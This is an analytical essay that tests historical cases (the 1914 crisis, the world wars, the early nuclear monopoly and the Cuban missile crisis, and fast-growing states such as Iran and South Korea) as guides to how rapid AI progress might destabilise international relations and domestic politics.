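The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks Germany fought because it feared Russia's growth. In the debate *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he argues that Germany's leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because this might be their last good chance to win such a war. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% in four years and was building railways that would bring its troops to the German border faster. According to the German foreign secretary's later recollection,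 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in May 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he didn't know how Germany could defeat it after that. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, admitted during the war that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense".

This is the commitment problem again, and technology plays only a modest part in it. Railways made Russia's population more useful to its army, but most of Russia's advantage came from the population itself and from economic growth. Politics mattered too, because Germany's military expansion after 1912 had provoked Russia and France into an even larger one. Yet Copeland's explanation is probably the most worrying for AI, because an army that grows by 40% in four years is growing by only about 9% a year, which is tiny compared with the change in power Aschenbrenner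 expects from superintelligence.

Two historians in the same debate dispute parts of this account. Marc Trachtenberg argues that Russian and French leaders also had preventive motives, so Germany was less unusual than Copeland suggests. Stephen Schuker replies that outside Germany, the people who thought this way were mostly soldiers with little political power. But he adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a stronger Russia would turn hostile. Their fear could have caused the war even if it was unjustified.

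Other historians stress misjudgement and chance. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads responsibility widely and writes that there is a smoking gun "in the hands of every major character". T. G. Otte's *July Crisis* emphasises the weakness and poor intellectual quality of Europe's leaders, according to Publishers Weekly.

Germany's worst misjudgement was probably its hope that Britain would stay neutral. Bethmann Hollweg tried to restrain Austria-Hungary once he realised that Britain would fight, but it was too late. Germany and Austria-Hungary had rushed everyone else, so they received fewer warnings that might have changed their minds.

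Luck also affected the murder. Another conspirator's bomb had bounced off the archduke's car that morning. Nobody told the drivers about a change of route, so they took a wrong turn, and the archduke's car stopped in front of Princip. Franz Ferdinand's death also removed one of the main opponents of a war with Serbia.

On this view, the same leaders might have blundered into war even with older weapons, and wiser or luckier leaders might have kept the peace even with modern ones. But bad luck could also have brought war sooner. The historian John Röhl argues in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge Blog, 2014) that people underestimate how close the great powers came to a general war in late 1912.

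These explanations can be combined. Fear of Russia's growth best explains Germany's willingness to fight, and faith in the offensive helps explain why leaders thought an advantage of a few years, or even a few days, could be decisive. Chance explains why the war began in 1914 rather than some other year. Clark is right that other governments took risks too, but Mombauer shows that Vienna and Berlin created the crisis deliberately, so "sleepwalking" poorly describes what they did.

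### From one war to the next

The Second World War grew partly out of the first, so it isn't an independent example. Defeat and the peace terms left many Germans wanting revenge, and the Depression, which new technology did little to cause, then helped bring Hitler to power.

Radio seems to have strengthened whoever was already in power, although people often credit it with the rise of fascism. Mussolini took power in 1922, two years before regular broadcasting began in Italy. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by the economist Maja Adena and colleagues, compared places with better and worse reception. It found that radio reduced support for the Nazis while the democratic government controlled broadcasting and increased it once Hitler did. Mass propaganda was probably more important for keeping the Nazi dictatorship popular than for creating it.

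Hitler wanted to conquer land in eastern Europe and had said so in *Mein Kampf*, long before he had the weapons to do it. Technology had more influence on his timing. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, partly because its new weapons would become obsolete while its rivals rearmed. *The Rise of Russia and the Outbreak of World War II* (Copeland, 2013) connects this war too with Russia's growing power. That may help explain the timing, but it explains Hitler's aims less convincingly, since he wanted Russian land whether or not Russia was rising.

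Japan is a clearer case of a country attacking before it fell too far behind. In July 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70%, and a year later the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japanese leaders attacked that December, while they still had enough fuel and ships to fight. The power shift they feared came more from American shipbuilding and control of oil than from any new technology.

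Mechanised warfare made conquest faster, which made a much bigger war possible, although it wasn't Hitler's reason for fighting. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, although France and its allies had more tanks, because the Germans had learned to use tanks, aircraft and radio together. If the attack had failed, the western front might have become another stalemate, and Hitler might not have been able to invade the Soviet Union a year later.

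Technology also made both wars far deadlier once they had begun. In the first, artillery caused most of the casualties on the western front, and railways and factories kept armies of millions fighting for four years. In the second, bombers destroyed whole cities. But some of the worst killing needed little technology. German forces let about three million Soviet prisoners of war die, mostly from hunger, disease and exposure, and German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews. Ideology and conquest explain those deaths much better than new technology does.

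### Was the period statistically unusual?

Even if technology contributed to these wars, such a violent period might have happened by chance. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tests this, using results he first published in 2018. His data come from the Correlates of War project and cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars are consistent with a constant risk. For wars with at least 7,061 deaths, the sizes fit a power law:

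probability of a war with x deaths ∝ x^(−1.53)

Under this law, extreme wars are less rare than one might expect. About 30% of the wars that exceed a given number of battle deaths also exceed ten times that number. A long run of small wars is therefore weak evidence about how large the next one could be.

Clauset calls a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of the wars in his data. The first row below follows from his totals.

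| Period | Large wars | Average time per large war |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting years but drawing each war's size at random from the historical list. About 11% of the simulations contained a burst of large wars like that of 1914–39, and about 62% contained a calm period like the one after 1940. The world wars were therefore an unusual cluster, but not unusual enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% threshold. The calm afterwards was ordinary, and it would have to last about another century to provide good evidence that the risk of large wars had fallen.

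This test shows only that chance could have produced the cluster, not that it did. The simulation keeps the real starting years, so it doesn't test whether chance could also explain why so many wars began between 1914 and 1939, but Clauset tried two other versions and got similar results. The main test also counts a war with 30,000 battle deaths the same as a world war, and it leaves out civilian deaths and the civil wars in Russia, Spain and China. With only 95 wars, the test could miss even a substantial change in the underlying risk.

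Clauset accepts that individuals can affect particular wars, but in a passage quoted by the University of Colorado (2018), he argues that the international system limits their effect on long-term patterns. He finds it a "profound mystery" that the risk looks so steady when population, trade and technology changed so much. If faster technological change greatly increased the risk of large wars, we would expect that risk to have risen over these two centuries. Its apparent steadiness is the best statistical evidence against a simple link between technological change and large wars, though rising trade or better diplomacy could have offset the effect.

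The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was similarly gloomy about the long peace in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force against countries they could realistically fight, so that the growing number of countries wouldn't distort the results. He found no steady decline over two centuries, although conflict became less common when the Cold War ended. He also found no evidence that wars had become less likely to escalate. He thought international orders, such as the American-led and Soviet-led blocs, reduced fighting among their members but could increase it between rival orders. On his account, political arrangements affect the risk of war more than the pace of invention does.

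Others think war really has declined. *Apparent decline of war* reports that annual battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s, and lists possible reasons, including more precise weapons and better ways to settle disputes. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), partly by dividing deaths by world population.

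Clauset objects that measuring war deaths per person assumes violence grows in step with population, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. His objection matters for explaining what causes wars. But deaths per person are the right measure of the average person's risk, and by that measure the decades after 1945 were much safer. Starting the comparison in the late 1940s does make the later decline look larger, because the Chinese civil war was still killing huge numbers of people. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since passed Clauset's threshold for a large war many times over, which weakens the more confident claims that such wars are obsolete.

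### Fast technology without great-power war

If rapid invention usually led to war between great powers, other periods of rapid invention should show it.

| Period | Technology | War between great powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1792–1815 | Weapons changed slowly | Almost continuous |
| 1871–1914 | Electric power, telephones, cars, aircraft | None within Europe until 1914, though Russia fought Japan in 1904–05 |
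| 1914–1945 | Tanks, bombers, radar, antibiotics | Two world wars |
| After 1945 | Jet airliners, satellites, computers, the internet | No direct war, apart from the United States and China in Korea |

The French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars lasted for most of 23 years, although the armies used muskets much like those of earlier generations. Political revolution and mass conscription changed war far more than new weapons did. By contrast, the economist Robert Gordon found that American productivity grew fastest between about 1920 and 1970. That period includes the Second World War, but also twenty-five years in which the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly.

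The peaceful periods are weaker counterexamples than they look. Between 1871 and 1914, new factories and railways made it possible to raise and supply the armies that fought the First World War, and industrial growth changed which countries were strongest, so technology may have been making war more likely for decades before it began. After 1945, nuclear weapons may have prevented wars that other new technologies might have encouraged. The pace of invention is therefore a poor guide to the risk of war by itself, and what the inventions do and who expects to gain from them matter more.

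The world wars are somewhat useful for thinking about AI, but they are a weak basis for forecasting. Since the second grew out of the first, they are closer to one example than two. They show that a gradual change in power can frighten a government into a disastrous war, but not how often this happens. The comparison is closest if governments expect a brief lead in AI to be decisive, since many generals in 1914 thought the same about mobilising a few days early. It is much weaker if AI advances quickly but countries that fall behind still expect to be safe.

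## What does the early nuclear age suggest?

The governments of 1914 feared a shift in power that would take years, but in 1945 the United States revealed a new weapon almost overnight, and no other country tested one until 1949. This makes the early nuclear age the closest historical test of a sudden technological lead. Aschenbrenner opens and closes his chapter on superintelligence with this period.

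### From fission to 25,000 warheads

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he couldn't convince anyone that it mattered. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin, and the United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years later. According to Situational Awareness, leading physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr still played down the possibility after 1938, much as many people now play down superintelligence. But people remember Szilard because he turned out to be right, and they have forgotten most of the scientists who predicted breakthroughs that never came.

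| Date | Event | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 2 | 0 |
| June 1948 | Soviet blockade of West Berlin begins | 50 | 0 |
| August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test | 170 | 1 |
| November 1952 | First American hydrogen bomb test | 840 | 50 |
| November 1955 | First Soviet test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | 2,400 | 200 |
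| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | 25,500 | 3,300 |

The warhead numbers are rounded year-end figures. The American ones are declassified official counts, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates. The American arsenal grew about 500-fold between the Berlin blockade and the missile crisis. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960.

### The second step was larger

Aschenbrenner thinks people overrate the atomic bomb relative to the hydrogen bomb. One night in March 1945, about 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb did similar damage with one plane, so it was a more efficient way to do what air forces could already do. The first hydrogen device had nearly 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and more explosive power than all the bombs of the Second World War combined. He thinks AGI would likewise do familiar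 work more cheaply, and that superintelligence, like the hydrogen bomb, would be the larger step.

The hydrogen bomb's greater yield did not give the United States a matching increase in power over the Soviet Union. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* recounts that President Truman ordered work on the bomb on 31 January 1950, four months after he announced the Soviet atomic test. The device the United States tested in 1952 weighed more than 70 tons, and no bomber could carry it. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion nine months later, and a true two-stage weapon in 1955. The hydrogen bomb mattered mainly because it made a war between the two countries far more destructive for both.

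In a footnote, Aschenbrenner adds that planners replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without adjusting their war plans. He cites Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on those plans as a young analyst. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, expected their plan to kill about 600 million people. Many of them would have been in China, which the plan targeted even if China stayed out of the war.

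Plans had lagged behind weapons from the start. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes Pincher, a 1946 plan for war with the Soviet Union. Its targets included oil refineries and factories for tanks and ball bearings, much like those American bombers had attacked in Germany and Japan. The lag persisted. The Kennedy administration announced a more flexible strategy in 1962, but according to *How Dangerous?* (Gavin 2020), President Nixon's defence secretary was stunned to find the old, rigid plan still in place a decade later.

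This is good evidence for asymmetric acceleration, since the weapons changed completely in seven years and the plans for using them took more than twenty. Slow adaptation wasn't the only reason for the delay, though. President Eisenhower chose to threaten massive retaliation in the 1950s partly because bombs were cheaper than large armies.

### Why didn't the United States attack?

A country about to lose a great advantage has a motive for preventive war, and some Americans publicly argued for one. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post. By then the Soviet Union already had a few bombs, so the American nuclear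 monopoly had ended.

Gentile also found the idea in secret papers from the monopoly years. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini Atoll advised the government to rethink what counted as an act of aggression. It wanted the armed forces to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent this advice to Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, noting that the choice was political. The proposal was closer to pre-emption than to preventive war, but the board left plenty of room to argue about what counted as preparing to attack.

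The war plans of these years all called for a quick atomic attack on Soviet industry once war had begun. They show how attractive striking first looked to planners, but they are weak evidence that anyone in charge meant to start a war.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had believed, according to a discussion of his work on H-Diplo, a forum for historians. His essay *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) follows the argument about such a war up to 1954. Even Eisenhower wondered, in a private 1953 memorandum, whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected the idea the next year.

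One reason nobody acted is that an attack probably wouldn't have won the war. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. In 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but wouldn't break the public's will, and might strengthen it. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. *NSC 68*, the government's main strategy paper of April 1950, listed war among four possible courses and rejected it, partly because an atomic attack alone was unlikely to make the Soviet leaders surrender.

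American leaders also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build its own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace his confidence partly to a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. He thought the United States and its allies controlled 97% of world output, and the secrecy meant that few people could challenge his reasoning. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. Officials who believed Groves had little reason to rush into war.

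*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives most weight to Americans' moral aversion to starting a war in explaining why the United States didn't strike first. Truman shared this aversion, writing in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." It is hard to tell how much it mattered while an attack looked unlikely to succeed, so the early 1950s are better evidence. By the end of 1952 the United States had about 840 warheads. The Soviet Union had perhaps 50 and no good way to deliver them to American cities, yet the United States didn't attack.

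This is weak evidence against Burdette and Demelash's suggestion that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it first. It is weak because American leaders never thought that losing their nuclear monopoly would leave them defenceless. A government that believed its AI lead was both decisive and about to disappear would be under much more pressure to attack.

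### What did the monopoly achieve?

Truman expected the bomb to bring great geopolitical advantages, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, but he didn't foresee how strongly Stalin would react. Stalin sped up his own bomb programme after Hiroshima. By the end of 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, had noticed that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations and had become more willing to cooperate.

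In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western part of Berlin, although it had no atomic bombs and the United States had used two of them less than three years earlier. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. American and British planes supplied more than two million people by air until Stalin gave up the blockade the following May.

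Avey's *Tempting Fate* argues that countries without nuclear weapons can challenge a nuclear power if they avoid actions that would make a nuclear strike worthwhile. Strong challengers have to be especially careful because they pose a bigger threat. The Berlin blockade fits this argument well, since the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the city but didn't shoot down the planes supplying it. The American nuclear monopoly may have limited the Soviet challenge, even though it didn't prevent it.

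By the list Avey uses, nuclear powers fought 16 wars against non-nuclear states between 1945 and 2010, while non-nuclear states fought 19 among themselves. This comparison understates how useful nuclear weapons are, because nuclear powers include most of the world's strongest countries, which tend to get into more wars anyway. Some scholars Avey cites find that nuclear superiority helps. Matthew Kroenig, for example, finds that the side with more warheads tends to win crises.

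An AI lead might be easier to use than the American atomic monopoly was. Stalin knew that Truman could hardly destroy Moscow over access to a railway line. A government with much better AI could disrupt a rival's communications or quietly surpass its weapons without killing large numbers of people, so its threats might be more believable.

### A brief chance of international control

Fear of the bomb also made people consider proposals that would normally have sounded absurd. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory at Los Alamos, finished a plan for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They thought inspections alone could never be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among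 several countries so that none would have a large head start if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

Zaidi and Dafoe think such a radical plan could become government policy because people had just lived through a terrible war, the United Nations was new, and the atomic scientists had enormous prestige. The plan had a technical flaw. Its drafters hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel so that it would work in power stations but not easily in bombs, but this proved impractical.

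Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His changes to the plan had made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original plan as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the United States had given up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan would make it give up both at once.

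Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons. His plan required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, kept the veto, and left each country to punish its own violators. Each side asked the other to take the main risk first. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Negotiations continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, as the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts.

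Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would probably have failed even with better policymaking. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet weaknesses. Many American officials preferred to rely on their country's lead, which they expected to keep, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946 turned the public against sharing anything. By mid-1946, the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

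International control of nuclear weapons seemed possible for less than a year. The main obstacle was that neither side would give up its advantage first, rather than that diplomacy was slow. Oppenheimer's group finished its plan seven months after Hiroshima and more than three years before the first Soviet test, and another year of talks would not have made Stalin accept inspectors. During an intelligence explosion, governments might have much less than seven months to write a treaty, and they would also have to overcome the same unwillingness to give up an advantage first.

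### How close was the missile crisis to nuclear war?

By 1962 the United States had nearly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to narrow the gap and partly to protect Cuba from an American invasion. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

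Several things went wrong that neither leader had ordered. The political scientist Scott Sagan investigated many of the American incidents for *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

| Date | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October | A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Because of a wiring mistake, an airfield in Wisconsin received it as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off | An officer drove onto the runway and signalled to the pilots to stop |
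| 27 October | Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, without permission from Moscow | Kennedy held back from the retaliation his advisers had planned |
| 27 October | Another American spy plane strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters chased it, and American fighters with nuclear missiles went to meet it | The pilot got back to Alaska |
| 27 October | American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force up a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo | The submarine surfaced and left |
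| 28 October | Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba about to hit Florida | Nothing exploded, and the operators found that someone had been running a test tape |

The submarine incident is the most famous, but the evidence for it is poor. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In his account, the captain calmed down after talking to two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, whom many people now credit with preventing a nuclear war. Arkhipov said the danger came later, after the submarine had surfaced and an American plane fired warning shots near it. Other Soviet submarine officers have doubted Orlov's version.

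Soviet forces also had nearly one hundred short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, most of which American leaders didn't know about. The Joint Chiefs favoured an invasion, and Soviet forces might have used these weapons against it. Historians have argued about whether the local Soviet commander could do so on his own authority. Early accounts suggested that he could, but later documents indicate that Moscow had ordered him not to. That is only partly reassuring, because the officers who shot down the spy plane hadn't waited for permission.

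Participants in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about the odds of war. Kennedy put them at between one in three and even, according to his speechwriter Ted Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought the risk had been small, because neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was willing to accept a nuclear war, but still too large for comfort.

A list of near misses doesn't settle how volatile the period was, because some incidents came closer to war than others. If the fighters in Wisconsin had taken off, they would have searched for Soviet bombers over North America and found none. The radar warning caused no retaliation. An invasion of Cuba or a torpedo fired at an American fleet would have been much more dangerous, because the other side would have had deaths to avenge and very little time to find out what had happened.

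### Luck or deterrence?

Some people think the world avoided nuclear war in these years by luck and shouldn't expect the luck to last. Others think fear of nuclear war made leaders careful and prevented a third world war. Gavin finds support for both views in the archives and doubts that more research will settle the question.

The missile crisis is good evidence that leaders feared war. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons against the United States if it invaded Cuba, and Khrushchev refused. Both superpower leaders made concessions they could have avoided if they had worried less about war. But Gavin argues that the Berlin and Cuban crises would have been unlikely in a world without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that the superpowers would necessarily have fought without them, since the Soviet Union was exhausted and the United States didn't want territory.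 If he is right, nuclear weapons deserve less credit for the long peace and helped cause the crises that threatened it.

The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence about how likely one was. Suppose the yearly chance had been constant since the first Soviet test 77 years ago. At 0.1% a year, the chance of getting this far without a nuclear war would be about 93%. At 1% it would be about 46%, and at 3% about 10%. So the record is some evidence against a risk as high as 3%, but it hardly helps distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further, because only survivors can make this calculation.

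Better evidence would show whether several independent checks stood behind each false alarm, which would mean the system was safer than the stories suggest, or whether avoiding disaster depended entirely on one officer's mood. Historians can partly reconstruct these checks for the American incidents but know much less about the Soviet ones. It would also help to know what Kennedy and Khrushchev would have done after a single nuclear explosion at sea, though they may not have known themselves.

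Deterrence probably explains why both leaders wanted a way out of the crisis, but not why no pilot, submarine captain or radar operator started a war before the leaders found one. Even if deterrence works well on leaders, a faster and more confusing confrontation would create more chances for an error by a subordinate or a machine to start a war.

### How is AI different?

Photographs of Hiroshima showed the public what an atomic bomb could do. The United States learned of the first Soviet test within days, because a plane picked up radioactive dust. A laboratory whose AI had crossed a dangerous threshold would leave no such trace. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that AI has had no demonstration similar to Hiroshima, but warns against the simple story that the shock of the bombing persuaded leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The first international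 nuclear authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency, opened only in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima.

AI is also useful for almost everything. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that most of the bomb's importance was military, and that even today nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Governments could therefore imagine giving up atomic bombs at little economic cost, while strict limits on AI would cost much more. Horowitz and Kahn add that even one old bomb changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. If so, falling slightly behind in AI would be less frightening than having no bomb. But they allow that superintelligence, the case that worries Aschenbrenner, could be an exception.

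Governments owned the early nuclear industry, so Truman could at least offer to put it under international control. Private companies now build the most advanced AI, so a government would have to gain control of their work before it could make a similar offer.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium, the scarce materials a bomb needs. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved many of them into China, and better algorithms can partly make up for having fewer. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Mauricio Baker, like Brundage, thinks chip inspections could make verification manageable if governments start developing the methods early. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Counting scarce materials can also mislead people, as it did Groves, whose near-monopoly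 of known uranium supplies didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb in four years.

Nobody has identified a level of AI at which a country could safely stop advancing, and this may be the most worrying difference from nuclear weapons, though Zaidi and Dafoe mention it only briefly. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union accept limits on their arsenals from the 1970s. Without a similar stopping point for AI, rivals could go on fearing each new advance, as the two superpowers did in the years before the Cuban missile crisis.

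## Do countries that modernise fast become unstable?

Fast change can destabilise a country internally as well as strain its relations with rivals. There is more evidence about this than about nuclear monopolies, because several countries have gone through something fairly close to the compressed century. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Japan's income per person in 1950 was about the same as Britain's in the 1830s. By 1973 Japan had almost caught up with Britain, so it had covered roughly 135 years of British growth in 23 years, nearly six times as fast. Part of this growth was recovery from the war.

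### Why might growth be dangerous?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that rapid growth can destabilise a country because it changes who has money faster than it changes who has power and status. People who have just become rich want political influence to match, while people whose trade or village is in decline lose their ties to the old order. Both groups have reasons to support a revolt, and it is easier to organise one once they have moved to a city. American officials in the early 1960s mostly assumed that growth made poor countries more peaceful, and they gave foreign aid partly for that reason.

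Olson also thought rapid growth could make most people poorer for a while. *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, a 2006 essay in The American Interest about his article, gives his reasons. A country has to consume less to invest more, prices often rise faster than wages, and a few people may get most of the gains. Suppose ten workers each earn 100, and a new machine raises the pay of three to 200 but cuts the pay of the other seven to 80. Average income rises by 16%, although most workers are worse off. A country with no experience of mass unemployment would have few ways to help them.

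Olson's examples included Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro. The essay judges his argument "at least half right", but criticises him for treating the Communist vote in 1950s Czechoslovakia as evidence, since the government controlled those elections. Olson thought it would be absurd to explain instability by growth alone.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, put more weight on institutions. Schools, cities and newspapers show people what they could have and draw them into politics, a process he called social mobilisation. If parties, courts and civil services develop more slowly, they can't handle the new demands, and the result is riots and coups. He expressed this as three ratios, which combine into one:

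instability = social mobilisation / (economic development × chances to get ahead × strength of institutions)

Nobody can measure all of these on a common scale, so the formula is only a short way to state the argument. Economic development is in the denominator, so growth by itself makes a country more stable. The danger comes from expectations that rise faster than the economy and the government can meet them. In 1960, South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Students led the protests that brought down the president that year, before the country's long boom had begun.

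Huntington's theory closely resembles asymmetric acceleration. He cites the political scientist Karl Deutsch's estimate that the main indicators of social mobilisation changed by about 0.1% a year in the modernising countries of the nineteenth century and about 1% a year in those of the twentieth. MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment uses the same tenfold speed-up.

### Seven attempts to catch up

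The growth rates below are rounded estimates for total output, and the Chinese ones come from official statistics.

| Country and period | Growth per year | What happened politically |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928–40 | 5% | Famine killed five to eight million people, and the secret police shot about 680,000 in 1937–38. The regime survived |
| China, 1957–62 | −2% | Famine killed perhaps 30 million people. The regime survived |
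| Iran, 1960–76 | Almost 10% | A revolution overthrew the monarchy in 1979 |
| Japan, 1950–73 | 9% | Huge protests in 1960, but free elections continued |
| South Korea, 1962–87 | 9–10% | Military rule, a second coup and a massacre of protesters in Gwangju, then a move to democracy |
| Taiwan, 1952–87 | 9% | Martial law throughout, then a peaceful move to democracy |
| China, 1978–2012 | 10% | The army killed hundreds of protesters in Beijing in 1989, possibly many more. The regime survived |

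The two episodes with by far the most deaths had the slowest growth, so speed alone can't explain the difference. China is the clearest comparison, because the same party ruled during both the Great Leap Forward and the reforms that began in 1978. Starting in 1958, Mao Zedong forced farmers into giant communes and had them make steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, so the state took grain that farmers needed to eat. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. After 1978 the party let families farm for themselves and tested many reforms in a few places first. The economy grew much faster than before, without another famine.

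Soviet planners also took grain by force, partly to pay for foreign machinery. The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that collective farming added little to industrial growth. If he is right, the Soviet Union could have industrialised almost as fast without the policy that caused the famine.

But speed and method are partly linked, because leaders in a hurry are more likely to use force. In February 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced economies and had to close the gap in ten, or its enemies would crush it. Because he feared a war, he wanted roughly the compression that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. A government that believed it was losing a race for superintelligence might use similar excuses to ignore objections at home.

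Iran is the best case for Olson and Huntington. The Shah broke up large estates, millions of people moved to the cities, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74. In 1975 he banned every party except his own, which left people with few legal ways to complain. Francis Fukuyama's foreword to Huntington's book calls the Iranian revolution the most notable example of social change outrunning political institutions. But Iran grew no faster than South Korea, and the revolution came after the boom had faltered. Inflation reached about 25% in 1977, the government cut spending, and many recent migrants lost their building jobs. Huntington also misjudged who would lead a revolt. EBSCO's *Huntington Examines Processes of Change in Developing Countries* notes that he, like nearly everyone else at the time, saw Islam in Iran as a largely conservative force.

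Japan, South Korea and Taiwan differed from Iran in several ways that may have mattered. All three gave tenant farmers land early, and their export industries hired huge numbers of people leaving the countryside. The American Interest emphasises clear rules, which the Allies largely imposed on Japan after 1945. South Korea and Taiwan also had American protection and governments that jailed their critics, so part of their stability was repression. With only seven cases and at least as many plausible explanations, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The cases do show that a country can grow at 9% or 10% a year for decades without collapsing or starving its people.

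### Larger samples

In Huntington's statistics for 67 countries, those that changed fastest on measures such as schooling, literacy and urbanisation were much less stable, with a correlation of about 0.65 between speed of change and instability. This may overstate the effect of speed, since many of the fastest-changing countries were also poor, newly independent and short of experienced officials.

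Economic growth shows a different pattern. None of the seven fastest-growing countries in his table had as many as ten deaths per million people from domestic violence between 1950 and 1962, but five of the six slowest-growing did. Rich countries grew faster and had less violence in this period, which explains much of the difference. Among 34 countries with incomes below $500 per person, growth and violence were almost unrelated.

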